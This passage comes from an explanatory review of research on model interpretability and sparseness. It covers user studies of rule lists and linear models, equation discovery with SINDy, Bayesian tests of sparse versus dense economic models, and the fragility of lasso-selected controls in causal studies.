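People took only 8 or 9 seconds longer when the rules had ten lines instead of two. The effect of repeating conditions was too small to distinguish from chance. New concepts slowed people down the most. In some versions, a combination of conditions was given a name, which the rules then used. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the combination was written out each time, even though this made the lines longer. Shortening an explanation by inventing terms may therefore make it harder to use.

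None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, but length could still cause mistakes. Lage and colleagues excluded everyone who failed the practice questions and told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty would mostly have shown up as extra time. Participants also rated longer rule sets as harder to use, but they may have disliked anything that slowed them down, because finishing quickly raised their rate of pay. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the work, reported the same pattern.

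The difference between the two sets of experiments probably comes from how people use each kind of model. Every input in a linear model affects every prediction, so a person with eight inputs must do eight multiplications. With a list of ten rules, they can scan for the one that applies and ignore the rest. This fits Dubova and colleagues' point that a large model can be easy to follow if only a few of its parts are active in each case.

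### Using a model and catching its mistakes

In the apartment experiments, the short, visible model did not help people make better decisions than the longer, hidden one did. Participants saw the model's prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. On typical apartments, they would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model. But people who saw the weights of the two-input model followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-input model with its weights hidden. The first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000. Its participants reported slightly more confidence in the short, visible model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the second experiment found no significant difference in confidence.

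Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether people would notice when the model was badly wrong. They invented an apartment with 726 square feet, one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-input model valued it at $1,516,000. With one bathroom, the valuation would have been $816,000, so the model added $700,000 for two extra bathrooms of little use in a one-bedroom apartment. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this overestimate less than people who could not. The effect sizes in the table are in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

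| Experiment | People | Guessing the model's predictions, with two visible weights | Correcting the overestimate, with any visible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | 0.9 better | 0.2 worse |
| 2. Typical American prices | 750 | 1.0 better | 0.3 worse |
| 3. Own estimate first | 1,000 | – | No difference |
| 4. Warning for half the participants | 800 | – | 0.4 worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

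The researchers suggest that people may have corrected the model less well because the weights distracted them from the apartment itself. People who had just worked out the model's prediction may also have started their own estimate from that high figure. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew there would be a model, and seeing the weights then made no difference. The fourth experiment tested the distraction explanation more directly. Participants no longer had to guess the model's predictions, and half of them saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved corrections whether or not people could see the weights, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights largely disappeared.

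The fourth experiment used only the two-input model, so the problem occurs even when there are few weights. This is a serious objection to the idea that a sparse model lets its users catch mistakes. But visible weights can still help someone who is looking for a model's flaws. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms.

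People can make different decisions with the same model depending on how it is presented. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people a model as a score that added up points and as a logically equivalent set of rules joined by "and" and "or". People relied more on the score but made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced the score's whole-number points with decimals, people behaved much as they did with the rules. Whole-number scorecards are popular because they look easy to use, but that may also lead people to trust them too readily.

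No direct replications of the apartment or alien experiments seem to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey in which user studies of explanations often gave inconsistent results on trust, understanding and performance. The finding about mistakes comes from one type of model and one task, with participants who were not property experts, so it may not apply to doctors or loan officers.

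### Whether people find shorter rules more convincing

People may be able to use a rule without believing it. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, asked people in the United States, Britain and Canada which of two rules was more plausible. The researchers took rules produced by learning algorithms and paired short ones with longer ones that covered about the same number of cases. One pair consisted of a rule that called a mushroom edible because of its smell and a rule with four conditions: broad gills, a smooth stalk, a single ring and brown spores. Participants knew enough about the topics to understand the rules, but not enough to know which rule was right.

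The researchers collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people in five related experiments, including 1,002 judgments in the main experiment on length. The table gives the results as Kendall's τ, a correlation that would be 1 if preference for a rule always rose with its extra length and −1 if it always fell.

| Topic | Pairs of rules | Judgments | Kendall's τ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents in a country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
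| Quality of living in a city | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.84 |
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | < 0.001 |

People preferred longer rules about cities and mushrooms, and length made no detectable difference for traffic and films. They did not prefer shorter rules on any topic. The strongest result is less secure than its p-value suggests, because it rests on only ten pairs of rules. The analysis also treated each judgment as independent, although the 250 judgments about mushrooms came from 84 people.

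Some participants may have misunderstood the word "and". If a host invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, the guests include people who are only friends and people who are only colleagues. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that each extra condition makes it cover more cases, when it covers fewer. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with a quiz that people could pass only if they understood "and" in its logical sense. The preference for longer rules about cities vanished, with τ falling from 0.20 to −0.03. For mushrooms it fell only from 0.37 to 0.28. The new quiz also excluded more people. In the mushroom test, 44% failed it, compared with 13% who failed the original quiz. The people who remained may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

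People also have sensible reasons to prefer longer explanations. The rule "if it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to identify an elephant, but somebody who has never seen one will learn more from a list that adds tusks, big ears and thick grey skin. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which doctors rejected the rules from a decision-tree program as too short. The doctors preferred explanations that showed the weight of every attribute, sorted into evidence for and against. In another study they cite, 100 students found larger models easier to understand when they knew the topic (employment terms), but preferred smaller models when the topic was unfamiliar (contact lenses).

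Other qualities may matter more than length. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) examined explanations that tell people what would have to change for them to get a different result. People's satisfaction depended mainly on whether the change was feasible and whether the explanation seemed trustworthy and complete, and had little to do with complexity. In the experiments by Piasini and colleagues, however, people favoured simpler explanations. Together, these studies do not show a general preference for either short or long explanations.

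### Why a convincing explanation may be less probable

In a famous experiment, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% of people chose the second answer, which cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If $B$ means that Linda is a bank teller, $F$ that she is an active feminist, and $L$ is the description of her, then

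$$P(B \text{ and } F \mid L) = P(B \mid L) \times P(F \mid B, L) \le P(B \mid L)$$

For example, if there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller, and an 80% chance that she is a feminist if she is one, the probability that she is both is only 4%. Psychologists call the mistake of judging the combination more likely than one of its parts the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people make it because they judge probability by resemblance, and a feminist bank teller sounds more like Linda than a bank teller does.

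The same thing can happen with explanations of a model. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a bank refused a loan partly because of the applicant's income, and if so, a 70% chance that a recent change of job also counted. Adding the job change makes the explanation more convincing but lowers the chance that it is entirely correct from 60% to 42%.

The conjunction fallacy applies less directly to the rules in the experiment. "All mushrooms with a white veil and a silky stalk are poisonous" covers fewer mushrooms than "all mushrooms with a white veil are poisonous", so it is more likely to be true. A preference for longer rules is therefore not always a mistake. The fallacy applies directly when an explanation asserts several facts about one case, as in the loan example.

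Fürnkranz and colleagues also tested whether people pay too little attention to sample size. In one pair of rules, the shorter predicted bad ratings for English-language films and was right for 518 of 995, or 52%. The longer covered only those released in 2010 and was right for 29 of 55, or 53%. The standard errors are about 1.6 and 6.7 percentage points, so the difference is well within sampling error. When participants saw figures like these, they tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage (τ = 0.24), but the number of films had no significant effect (τ = −0.08). Neglecting sample size can favour long rules, because they usually cover fewer cases and can fit those cases more closely by chance.

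A single condition that looks relevant may also be enough to make a rule convincing. Other participants rated how relevant each property was to whether a mushroom is poisonous. People tended to prefer the rule that contained the most relevant property (τ = 0.27), but not the one with the higher average relevance (τ = −0.11). A longer rule has more chances to include a property that people find highly relevant. But extra details can also make a claim less convincing. In a study of forensic evidence that the researchers cite, people who heard weak evidence of guilt tended to become less convinced that the accused was guilty.

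Convincing explanations can lead people to rely on a model too much. Lage and colleagues cite a study of software that helps doctors make decisions, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also led to over-reliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented the over-reliance but reduced trust.

### A short equation with no known mechanism

Many experiments measure understanding by whether people can predict what a model will do. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses this measure but treats prediction as only one part of understanding. A person can predict that a kettle will boil in three minutes without knowing anything about electricity. Scientists usually want to know the mechanism as well.

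The difference matters in equation discovery, which uses computers to find equations in scientific data. In a popular method called SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), a researcher starts with measurements of a changing quantity, such as the concentration of a chemical at many points along a pipe. The researcher estimates how fast the quantity is changing at each point and lists terms that might explain the change, such as the concentration, its square and its slope. A sparse regression then selects the few terms that form the equation.

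Researchers often describe the resulting equations as interpretable because they are short. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, argue that this confuses being short with being interpretable. They list 16 papers on finding equations and infer what "interpretable" means in each. All 16 associate it with sparseness. Eight also associate it with being able to see how an equation behaves over a range of inputs, which is close to legibility, and only two with knowing the physical mechanism.

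Their main example is an imaginary discovery. A researcher studies the concentration $c$ of a substance at position $x$ and time $t$, and sparse regression produces an equation that predicts new data well. Rearranged to give $c_t$, the rate at which the concentration changes over time, it is

$$c_t = -\lambda_1 c_x + \lambda_2 c_{xx} + \lambda_3 c - \lambda_4 |c_x|\, c$$

Here $c_x$ is the slope of the concentration from place to place, and $c_{xx}$ is how quickly that slope changes. A physicist would recognise the first three terms on the right, which describe a current carrying the substance along, the substance spreading out from areas of high concentration, and a chemical reaction that produces more of it. The fourth term makes the substance disappear fastest where the concentration is high and also changes sharply from place to place, which no known process does.

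The fourth term is still legible. If $\lambda_4$ is 0.1, the concentration is 2 and the slope is 3, the term lowers the rate of change by $0.1 \times 3 \times 2 = 0.6$. If the slope is zero, the term has no effect. A student could do this calculation without knowing why the substance disappears.

The first two terms are different because physicists can derive them. Suppose the current moves at speed $v$ and the substance spreads at a rate $D$, both constant. The amount passing any point per second is

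$$q = vc - D c_x$$

If no substance is created or destroyed, the concentration in a short stretch of pipe rises only when more flows in than flows out. If $q_x$ is how quickly the flow $q$ changes along the pipe, this gives

$$c_t = -q_x = -v c_x + D c_{xx}$$

$\lambda_1$ is the speed of the current and $\lambda_2$ is the rate of spreading. An engineer who doubles the speed of the current knows that $\lambda_1$ will double. But nobody knows what would change $\lambda_4$, so we can't tell whether the equation would still hold in a wider pipe or at a higher temperature.

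Rowan and Doostan argue that the fourth term should not be dismissed as an error just because it matches nothing in physics. In their view, scientists who accept only terms they already recognise will never discover anything new. They propose that a model in the physical sciences is interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is a measured component of a model that they can derive. They accept the odd consequence that a newly discovered basic principle would not be interpretable, because there would be nothing deeper to derive it from.

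Knowledge of the subject also affects whether a short equation is safe to use outside the range of the data. In another of their examples, a regression finds that a force $F$ on the end of a beam moves it by

$$u = \lambda_1F - \lambda_2F^2$$

If $\lambda_1$ is 2 and $\lambda_2$ is 0.1, the predicted movement rises until the force reaches 10, then falls. An engineer would know that pushing a beam harder does not make it bend less, and would ignore that part of the curve. If $F$ were instead hours of study and $u$ a student's test score relative to the average, the equation would be just as short, but it would be much harder to tell whether the decline was real.

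Rowan and Doostan also argue that a complicated formula can be interpretable. Their example is a long expression, with exponentials inside a logarithm, for the energy stored in a stretched material. They consider it interpretable because scientists know that it represents stored energy, which would remain true if a large neural network replaced it. This example is less convincing, because knowing what a formula represents does not explain why it has its particular form. By their reasoning, the mysterious fourth term would also be interpretable, because scientists know that it represents a loss of the substance.

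### Why scientists still value sparse equations

The astronomer Johannes Kepler published his third law of planetary motion in 1619. It says that the square of the time a planet takes to orbit the sun, $T$, is proportional to the cube of its average distance, $r$. The law is short and accurate, but Kepler did not know why it was true. About 70 years later, Isaac Newton explained it with his theory of gravity. For a circular orbit, the sun's pull must equal the force needed to keep the planet moving in a circle:

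$$\frac{GMm}{r^2} = \frac{4\pi^2mr}{T^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2}{GM}r^3$$

Here $M$ is the sun's mass, $m$ is the planet's mass and $G$ is a constant. The cube in Kepler's law comes from the square in Newton's law of gravity. The planet's mass cancels out, so the same law holds for every planet.

Rowan and Doostan use this history to defend sparse equations. A short equation may not explain anything when researchers find it, but someone may later derive it from a deeper theory. The equation can then help confirm the theory, as Kepler's laws did for Newton's. A large neural network might predict a planet's position equally well, but it is unlikely that anyone could ever derive its exact formula from physical principles.

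A short equation may take a long time to derive, and the mechanism behind it need not be simple. Scientists knew the simple laws relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas for decades before they could explain them by the motion of huge numbers of molecules. The hope of finding a short equation also depends on the assumption that nature follows a few simple principles. Rowan and Doostan consider this assumption a useful prejudice that fails for some complex systems.

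Their defence applies only to equations that someone might eventually derive. Engineers often need a formula for how a particular material stretches, and they usually get it by measuring the material. Rowan and Doostan doubt that sparseness has much value in such a formula, because the engineers do not expect to derive it from anything more basic.

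## How many inputs sparse models use

The lasso produces a short list of inputs whether or not an outcome has few causes, so the length of the list is poor evidence of how many inputs matter. A fairer test needs a method that can return a long list as easily as a short one. Giannone and colleagues developed such a method, and their 2021 study in *Econometrica* found support for a sparse model in only one of six applications.

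### A model that can be sparse or dense

Their method is a linear model with a prior that statisticians call spike-and-slab. Each input has a probability $q$ of entering the model. If it enters, its weight comes from a normal distribution centred on zero. If it does not, its weight is exactly zero:

$$\beta_j \sim \begin{cases} \text{normal}(0,\ \sigma^2\gamma^2) & \text{with probability } q \\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1-q \end{cases}$$

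Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The value of $q$ controls how sparse the model is, and $\gamma^2$ controls how strongly the method shrinks the weights of the inputs it includes, with a smaller $\gamma^2$ shrinking them more. When $q$ is 1, the model includes every input and the method becomes ridge regression. When $q$ is small and $\gamma^2$ is large, the model includes only a few inputs and the method hardly shrinks their weights.

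Giannone and colleagues estimate $q$ and $\gamma^2$ separately because a model that cannot shrink its weights can avoid overfitting only by dropping inputs. Such a model would look sparse almost automatically, even if every input mattered a little.

Before seeing the data, they treat every value of $q$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. They do not set a prior on $\gamma^2$ directly. Like Riha and colleagues, they start from $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that the inputs explain. With $k$ possible inputs on a common scale,

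$$R^2 = \frac{qk\gamma^2}{qk\gamma^2 + 1}$$

and every value of $R^2$ is also equally likely in advance. Suppose there are 100 inputs and $R^2$ is 0.5, so that $qk\gamma^2 = 1$. If $q$ is 0.05, about five inputs enter, $\gamma^2$ is 0.2 and a typical weight is about 0.45 (taking the noise to have variance 1). If $q$ is 1, all 100 enter, $\gamma^2$ is 0.01 and a typical weight is 0.1. The same explanatory power can come from five large weights or 100 small ones, and the prior does not favour either.

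The data then change these probabilities. A flat prior on $q$ makes every model size $s$ equally likely in advance, so the probability of a size after seeing the data (its posterior probability) is proportional to

$$p(y \mid s) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, s)$$

Each term is the probability that models of size $s$ give to one observation after learning from the earlier ones. A size therefore becomes more probable when its models predict well, and useless inputs make it less probable. Small advantages multiply, so if models of one size give each of 100 observations a probability 5% higher than models of another size do, the first size ends up about 130 times as probable.

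### Six economic datasets

Giannone and colleagues chose datasets that other economists had used for prediction with many inputs. The table lists the number of possible inputs for each dataset and the method's results on model size.

| Outcome | Possible inputs | Observations | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 months | About 30 |
| Economic growth of countries, 1960–85 | 60 | 90 countries | All or nearly all |
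| Yearly US equity premium | 16 | 68 years | Little information |
| Monthly returns on US shares | 144 | About 1.4 million | Intermediate |
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 state-years | Very few |
| Court rulings on government seizure of property | 138 | 312 circuit-years | All or nearly all |

In models of the equity premium, which is how much more investors earn from shares than from short-term government debt, the most probable number of inputs was the full 16. But the posterior probabilities had barely moved from the flat prior, so 68 years of data could not settle how many inputs to use. For individual shares, many models were sampled in proportion to their posterior probability, and none had fewer than ten inputs.

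In general, the larger the model, the more it shrank its weights. This is how the larger models avoided overfitting.

The number of inputs depends on how the researchers encoded the data. The 144 inputs for shares come from 36 characteristics, such as a company's size and past profits, each recorded as four yes-or-no inputs for very low, low, high and very high. The 284 inputs for murder come from a much shorter list, including police numbers, prisoners, unemployment, income and beer consumption, which earlier researchers expanded with squares, products and time trends. A model that uses "very few of 284" inputs therefore uses very few of the terms in this expanded list.

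### Which inputs belong in the model

Models can average 30 inputs even if the method has not identified 30 that matter. For industrial production, the most probable value of $q$ was about 0.23, which corresponds to about 30 of the 130 inputs. The same 30 inputs could appear in every model, or each of the 130 could appear in 23% of the models. The average model has about 30 inputs in both cases, but the analyst can list the inputs that matter only in the first case.

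The actual result was closer to the second case. Giannone and colleagues calculated the share of draws in which each input appeared. In five of the six datasets, including industrial production and share returns, they found no group of inputs that the models systematically left out. They suggest this may be partly because the inputs contain overlapping information.

Only the murder data gave a clear pattern, and even there the most common input, the square of income, appeared in just 65% of draws. Another input appeared in about 10%, and the rest appeared much less often.

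The researchers also examined the draws with very low $q$ separately, as if an analyst had insisted on a small model from the start. In these draws, some inputs stood out more clearly and others dropped out more consistently. An analyst who assumes sparseness may therefore see a pattern that comes partly from the assumption. Some uncertainty about the inputs still remained, and it matters more in small models because two different sets of three inputs may share very little information, while two sets of 30 may share most of theirs.

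### Simulations with a known model size

Giannone and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which they knew how many inputs mattered. Each dataset had 200 observations of 100 correlated inputs, and 5, 10 or all 100 inputs had a non-zero weight. The inputs explained 5%, 25% or 50% of the variation in the outcome. The researchers simulated 100 datasets for each of the nine combinations.

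When the inputs explained 25% or 50% of the variation, the most probable value of $q$ was usually close to its true value, even when all 100 inputs mattered. When they explained only 5%, it was usually close to zero regardless of the true value. Weak signals therefore make an outcome look sparser than it is, so any sparse result in noisy data warrants caution.

On the same datasets, the lasso kept roughly the right share of inputs only when few inputs mattered and those few explained a lot. When all 100 mattered, it kept far too few.

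Suppose uncorrelated inputs together explain 25% of the variation in an outcome. If five matter equally, each explains 5%, so its correlation with the outcome is $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.22. With 200 observations, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.07, so each correlation is roughly three standard errors from zero. If 100 matter equally, each explains 0.25% and has a correlation of 0.05, which is less than one standard error. The lasso removes such inputs as noise, although together they explain a quarter of the variation.

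The comparison was somewhat unfair to the lasso because the researchers set its penalty with a formula designed for statistical inference, and cross-validation would usually have kept more inputs. But economists do use that formula, and a reader who sees only the short list of inputs it produces cannot tell whether the true model is sparse or dense.

In their *Supplement to "Economic Predictions with Big Data"* (2021), Giannone and colleagues looked for situations that would mislead their own method. Changing the shape of the distribution of the true weights made little difference, and the method also coped when five inputs had large weights and the other 95 had tiny ones. But it often pointed to a dense model when the true model was sparse, if the few inputs that mattered were almost identical to the hidden factors behind all the others and explained only 25% of the variation. The researchers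 question whether this was an error, because a combination of the other inputs could stand in for the few that mattered. This is reasonable if the goal is prediction, but an analyst who wanted to know the true inputs would still have the wrong answer.

### Accuracy with five or ten inputs

Giannone and colleagues then checked whether small models predict new cases less well. For industrial production, they fitted the models to data from 1960 to 1969, predicted each month of 1970, added a year of data and repeated this 45 times. For economic growth, they fitted the models to a random half of the countries, predicted the other half and repeated this 100 times.

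They compared an average over models of every size, weighted by posterior probability, with averages restricted to models with at most five or ten inputs. Their main measure was the log predictive score, the logarithm of the probability that a model had assigned to the observed outcome. This score rewards accurate estimates of uncertainty as well as predictions close to the outcome.

Small models generally predicted less well, except on the murder data. For the equity premium, model size made little difference. The ranking by mean squared error, which measures only the point forecasts, was mostly similar. In the court data, however, the model with all 138 inputs earned its high score by giving wider ranges when its point forecasts were poor.

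An average of many five-input models may use dozens of inputs, so it is not a short explanation. Someone who wants a list of five inputs has to pick one model. When the researchers picked the most probable model with at most five or ten inputs, accuracy usually fell further. They also tried the lasso and several methods that add inputs one at a time. In a few cases, one of these did slightly better than the average over all models.

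The loss varied a lot. For industrial production, the mean squared errors of all the methods were between about 0.76 and 0.89, so the largest was at most about 17% above the smallest. For individual shares, all the errors rounded to 0.97. With 1.4 million observations, a very small advantage is enough to rule out the smallest models, but an investor might not notice the difference in any one forecast.

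A good small model may exist even if these methods did not find it. Giannone and colleagues searched the individual models that their method had visited for the one that did best on all the test data. The average over all models had a mean squared error higher than this model's by 5% for murder rates, 25% for industrial production, 29% for economic growth and 45% for court rulings. But the researchers selected this model on the same data they used to score it, so part of its success is luck, and nobody could have chosen it in advance.

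### The choice of prior

Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, argue that the method makes models look denser than they are. They reran it on every dataset except the one on individual shares. They mainly worry that the method can hardly distinguish leaving an input out from including it with a weight close to zero, because the two give nearly the same predictions. An input could then appear in half of the draws and still have no effect on the predictions. In the equity premium data, for example, two inputs appeared in 46% and 44% of draws, but their weights clustered around zero and were positive about as often as negative.

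To test this, they added two columns of random numbers to each dataset. A good method should leave them out.

| Dataset | Observations | First random input appears | Second random input appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 659 | 12.2% | 21.1% |
| Murder rates | 576 | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Court rulings | 312 | 20.0% | 18.7% |
| Economic growth | 90 | 56.1% | 55.2% |
| Equity premium | 68 | 71.0% | 48.4% |

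The method did worst on the two smallest datasets. In the equity premium data, one random input appeared more often than all but two of the 18 inputs. Fava and Lopes drew only one pair of random inputs for each dataset, so another pair might have given different figures.

These results are less damaging than they look. Every input starts with a 50% chance of being included, so a figure near 50% mostly means that the data were uninformative, as Giannone and colleagues had already reported for the equity premium. A useless input with a tiny weight also does little harm in a dense model. In the court data, the two random inputs appeared in about 20% of draws, while 106 of the 138 real inputs appeared in more than half, so the dense result there cannot come simply from a tendency to include everything.

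For industrial production, the real inputs appeared in roughly 23% of draws on average, and the random ones appeared almost as often. This strengthens the second finding of Giannone and colleagues, because a method that barely separates real inputs from random numbers cannot produce a reliable list of inputs.

Fava and Lopes also changed the prior for the weights of included inputs from a normal distribution to Student's t-distribution, which allows more very large values. With the most extreme version of the t-distribution, only seven of the 130 inputs for industrial production appeared in more than half of the draws, so an economist might think the model was sparse. In the court data, the number of inputs above that threshold fell from 106 to 30. The murder data gave the same sparse result with every version.

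Seven is the number of inputs that appear in more than half of the draws, while the earlier figure of 30 is the number of inputs in a typical model, so the two are not directly comparable. If seven inputs each appeared in 60% of draws and the other 123 each appeared in 20%, only seven would appear in more than half of the draws, but the average model would have $7 \times 0.6 + 123 \times 0.2 = 28.8$ inputs.

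The fall in the court data is still large, so the estimated model size depends on the prior, as Giannone and colleagues had acknowledged it might. They reported similar results with a mixture of two normal distributions, one wide and one narrow, but the t-distribution is also a reasonable prior and gives a different answer.

It is less clear that the t-distribution gives a better answer. In a simulation with 68 observations and 16 inputs, Fava and Lopes made only three inputs matter. Both priors found the right three when there was little noise. When there was more noise and the three inputs explained about 28% of the variation, the normal prior included two useless inputs in more than half of the draws. The most extreme t-distribution avoided this mistake, but because it was stricter about all inputs, it missed one of the three real ones in more than half of the draws.

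Fava and Lopes did not compare the two priors on held-out data, so their results do not challenge the finding that small models lose accuracy. They say they do not contradict the conclusion of Giannone and colleagues, and they agree that economists should not assume sparseness without evidence. Their criticism is a good reason to distrust exact figures such as "30 of 130", but it does not show that the outcomes are sparse.

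*The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo* (2026), a later study of investment returns, also found little support for small models. Economists often explain differences in returns with about five factors, such as the return on the market as a whole. The study estimated the probability that each factor belongs in the model, much as Giannone and colleagues did, and found strong evidence for a dense one. A prior that favoured few factors made the model perform worse, although the model still did better than earlier ones, particularly on new data.

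### Sparse controls in studies of cause and effect

Economists also use the lasso to estimate the effect of one thing on another, such as a policy on crime. They need to adjust for other differences between places or people, using variables called controls. In a popular method, post-double-selection, the researcher uses the lasso once to find controls that predict the outcome and again to find controls that predict the treatment (the thing whose effect they want to know). The researcher then runs least squares with the treatment and every control that either step selected. The method assumes that a few controls are enough to remove nearly all of the bias.

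*The Fragility of Sparsity* (Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard, 2023) examines how estimates change when researchers code the same controls differently, for example by choosing another baseline category. Suppose average wages are 10 in regions A, B, C and D and 13 in region E. If A is the baseline, the model needs one non-zero weight, +3 for E. If E is the baseline, it needs four, each of them −3. Least squares gives the same predictions in both cases. But the lasso penalizes the sum of absolute weights, which is 3 in the first case and 12 in the second, so it may select different controls.

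A similar problem arises when researchers subtract a constant from an input before squaring it. The single term $(x-5)^2$ expands to $x^2 - 10x + 25$, so one weight becomes two, plus a constant. Choosing the inputs before looking at the outcome does not solve this, because there may be many equally natural ways to choose them.

Kolesár and colleagues reanalysed three published studies. The first examined whether legal abortion later reduced crime. The second, by Ferrara, examined whether the deaths of white soldiers in the Second World War opened semi-skilled jobs to Black workers in the American South. The third, by Enke, examined how moral values affected voting for Donald Trump. The table shows how far the estimated effects moved when Kolesár and colleagues changed something that doesn't affect least-squares estimates.

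| Study | Controls | Observations | What changed | Movement in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion and crime | 294 | 576 | Which redundant controls to drop | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| War deaths and jobs | 2,252 | 4,903 | Baseline state and year, and redundant controls for Delaware | More than 3 |
| Moral values and votes | 824 to 1,068 | 1,544 to 2,852 | Baseline categories, such as religion or occupation | About 0.3 to 0.5 |

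The estimate in the jobs study ranged widely, from 0.24 to 0.66, partly because Ferrara kept the controls with large t-statistics instead of selecting them with the lasso. When Kolesár and colleagues used post-double-selection on the same data, the estimate moved by only about two-thirds of a standard error. The estimate in the voting study, where only the baseline categories changed, moved even less.

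Other arbitrary choices changed the results more. When the researchers varied the constant subtracted before taking powers of the crime controls, the estimated effect of abortion on violent crime ranged from −0.24 to +0.11. The choice of constant could therefore determine whether abortion appeared to reduce or increase violent crime, although the size of the effect was uncertain at both extremes.

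These choices matter less for prediction, because an analyst can check predictions on held-out cases and errors on individual cases may average out. Held-out data cannot show whether an estimated effect is right, so readers need to know how the researchers wrote the controls. Kolesár and colleagues examined 47 highly cited papers that used such methods and could not work this out for 76% of them.

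### Testing whether a few controls are enough

The estimates might be reliable if researchers could find the one version of the controls that is sparse. Kolesár and colleagues developed two tests of whether a given version is sparse.

The first compares the sparse estimate of the effect with the least-squares estimate. If a few controls are enough, both methods estimate the same effect, and their estimates should differ only by chance. A larger gap is evidence against sparseness and therefore against the sparse estimate, although some researchers report that estimate as a check on the least-squares one.

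The second test checks whether least squares fits the data better than the lasso by more than chance can explain. Least squares always fits better because it uses every control. In the crime data, which has 576 observations, 294 useless controls would reduce the squared error by about 294/576, or 51%, by fitting noise. If the reduction is clearly greater than chance can explain, the controls that the lasso dropped must contain real information. The researchers applied this test to the outcome and the treatment separately.

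The table gives the p-values for the controls as reported in the original studies. Sparseness is usually rejected when the p-value is below 5%.

| Outcome | Gap between estimates | Fit to the outcome | Fit to the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 81.7% | 9.5% | **0.3%** |
| Property crime | 82.6% | 12.0% | 28.8% |
| Murder | 21.0% | 43.3% | **0.4%** |
| Black workers in semi-skilled jobs | **0.0%** | **0.0%** | 34.5% |
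| Vote for Trump compared with earlier Republicans | 6.1% | 13.0% | **0.2%** |
| Vote for Trump in 2016 | 94.6% | **0.0%** | **0.1%** |
| Vote for Trump in the primaries | 15.5% | 9.6% | **0.0%** |

At least one test rejects sparseness for six of the seven outcomes. Running three tests on each outcome raises the chance of a false alarm, but every rejection in the table has a p-value of 0.4% or less, so correcting for this with a stricter threshold would not change the count. Kolesár and colleagues also ran the tests on simulated data in which the outcome and the treatment were pure noise, so sparseness held by construction. The tests rejected sparseness in at most about 6% of these cases, close to the intended 5%.

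They then tried the alternative ways of writing the controls. For five of the seven outcomes, no version passed all the tests, so the fault in those cases is probably not just an unlucky choice of baseline.

A high p-value is weaker evidence, because the researchers could not work out how often the tests would miss a real failure of sparseness. The first test has little chance of detecting one in the murder data. The least-squares estimate there is 2.24, far from the sparse estimate of −0.13, but its standard error is 2.82, so the gap could easily be chance.

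### Two results from the same crime data

Giannone and colleagues found a sparse model for murder, while Kolesár and colleagues rejected sparseness in the same data. Both teams used the same 576 observations and the expanded version of the abortion study's controls that Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen created in 2014.

The two results concern different questions. Giannone and colleagues asked how many controls help to predict changes in the murder rate, in a model that always includes the abortion rate. The closest test by Kolesár and colleagues, for fit to the outcome, does not reject sparseness for murder either (its p-value is 43.3%). The rejection comes from their test for fit to the treatment, which checks whether a few controls are enough to predict the abortion rate, a question Giannone and colleagues did not study.

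Someone who only wants to predict murder rates does not need to explain abortion rates. Someone who wants to know the effect of abortion on murder does, because even controls that barely affect the outcome can bias the estimate if they are also related to the treatment. Take 100 uncorrelated controls with variance 1. Each has a weight of 0.02 on the outcome and 0.1 on the treatment, and the remaining noise in both has variance 1. The treatment then has variance $100 \times 0.1^2 + 1 = 2$. If the analyst leaves out all the controls, the bias in the estimated effect is

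$$\frac{100 \times 0.02 \times 0.1}{2} = 0.1$$

but the mean squared error of the predictions rises by only 2%. If the true effect were −0.1, the estimate would be about zero. The model without controls would still be almost as good at predicting the outcome.

The two studies therefore do not conflict on murder. Giannone and colleagues did not analyse violent or property crime. The test for fit to the outcome did not reject sparseness for those crimes either, but the p-values of 9.5% and 12.0% were closer to rejection.

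The agreement on murder is not strong evidence that murder has few causes. Simulations by Giannone and colleagues show that weak signals can make an outcome look sparse, and noisy data also make it harder for the tests to reject sparseness. The rejection on the treatment side is also somewhat uncertain. Its p-value rose to 26% for some choices of the constant that the researchers subtracted before taking powers, and for murder and one other outcome, at least one version of the controls passed every test.

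## Why choosing a few inputs makes the choice unstable

Overlap between inputs may be one reason Giannone and colleagues could not tell which ones predict industrial production. A model with just two inputs can illustrate how overlap makes a short list of inputs unstable.

### Two overlapping inputs

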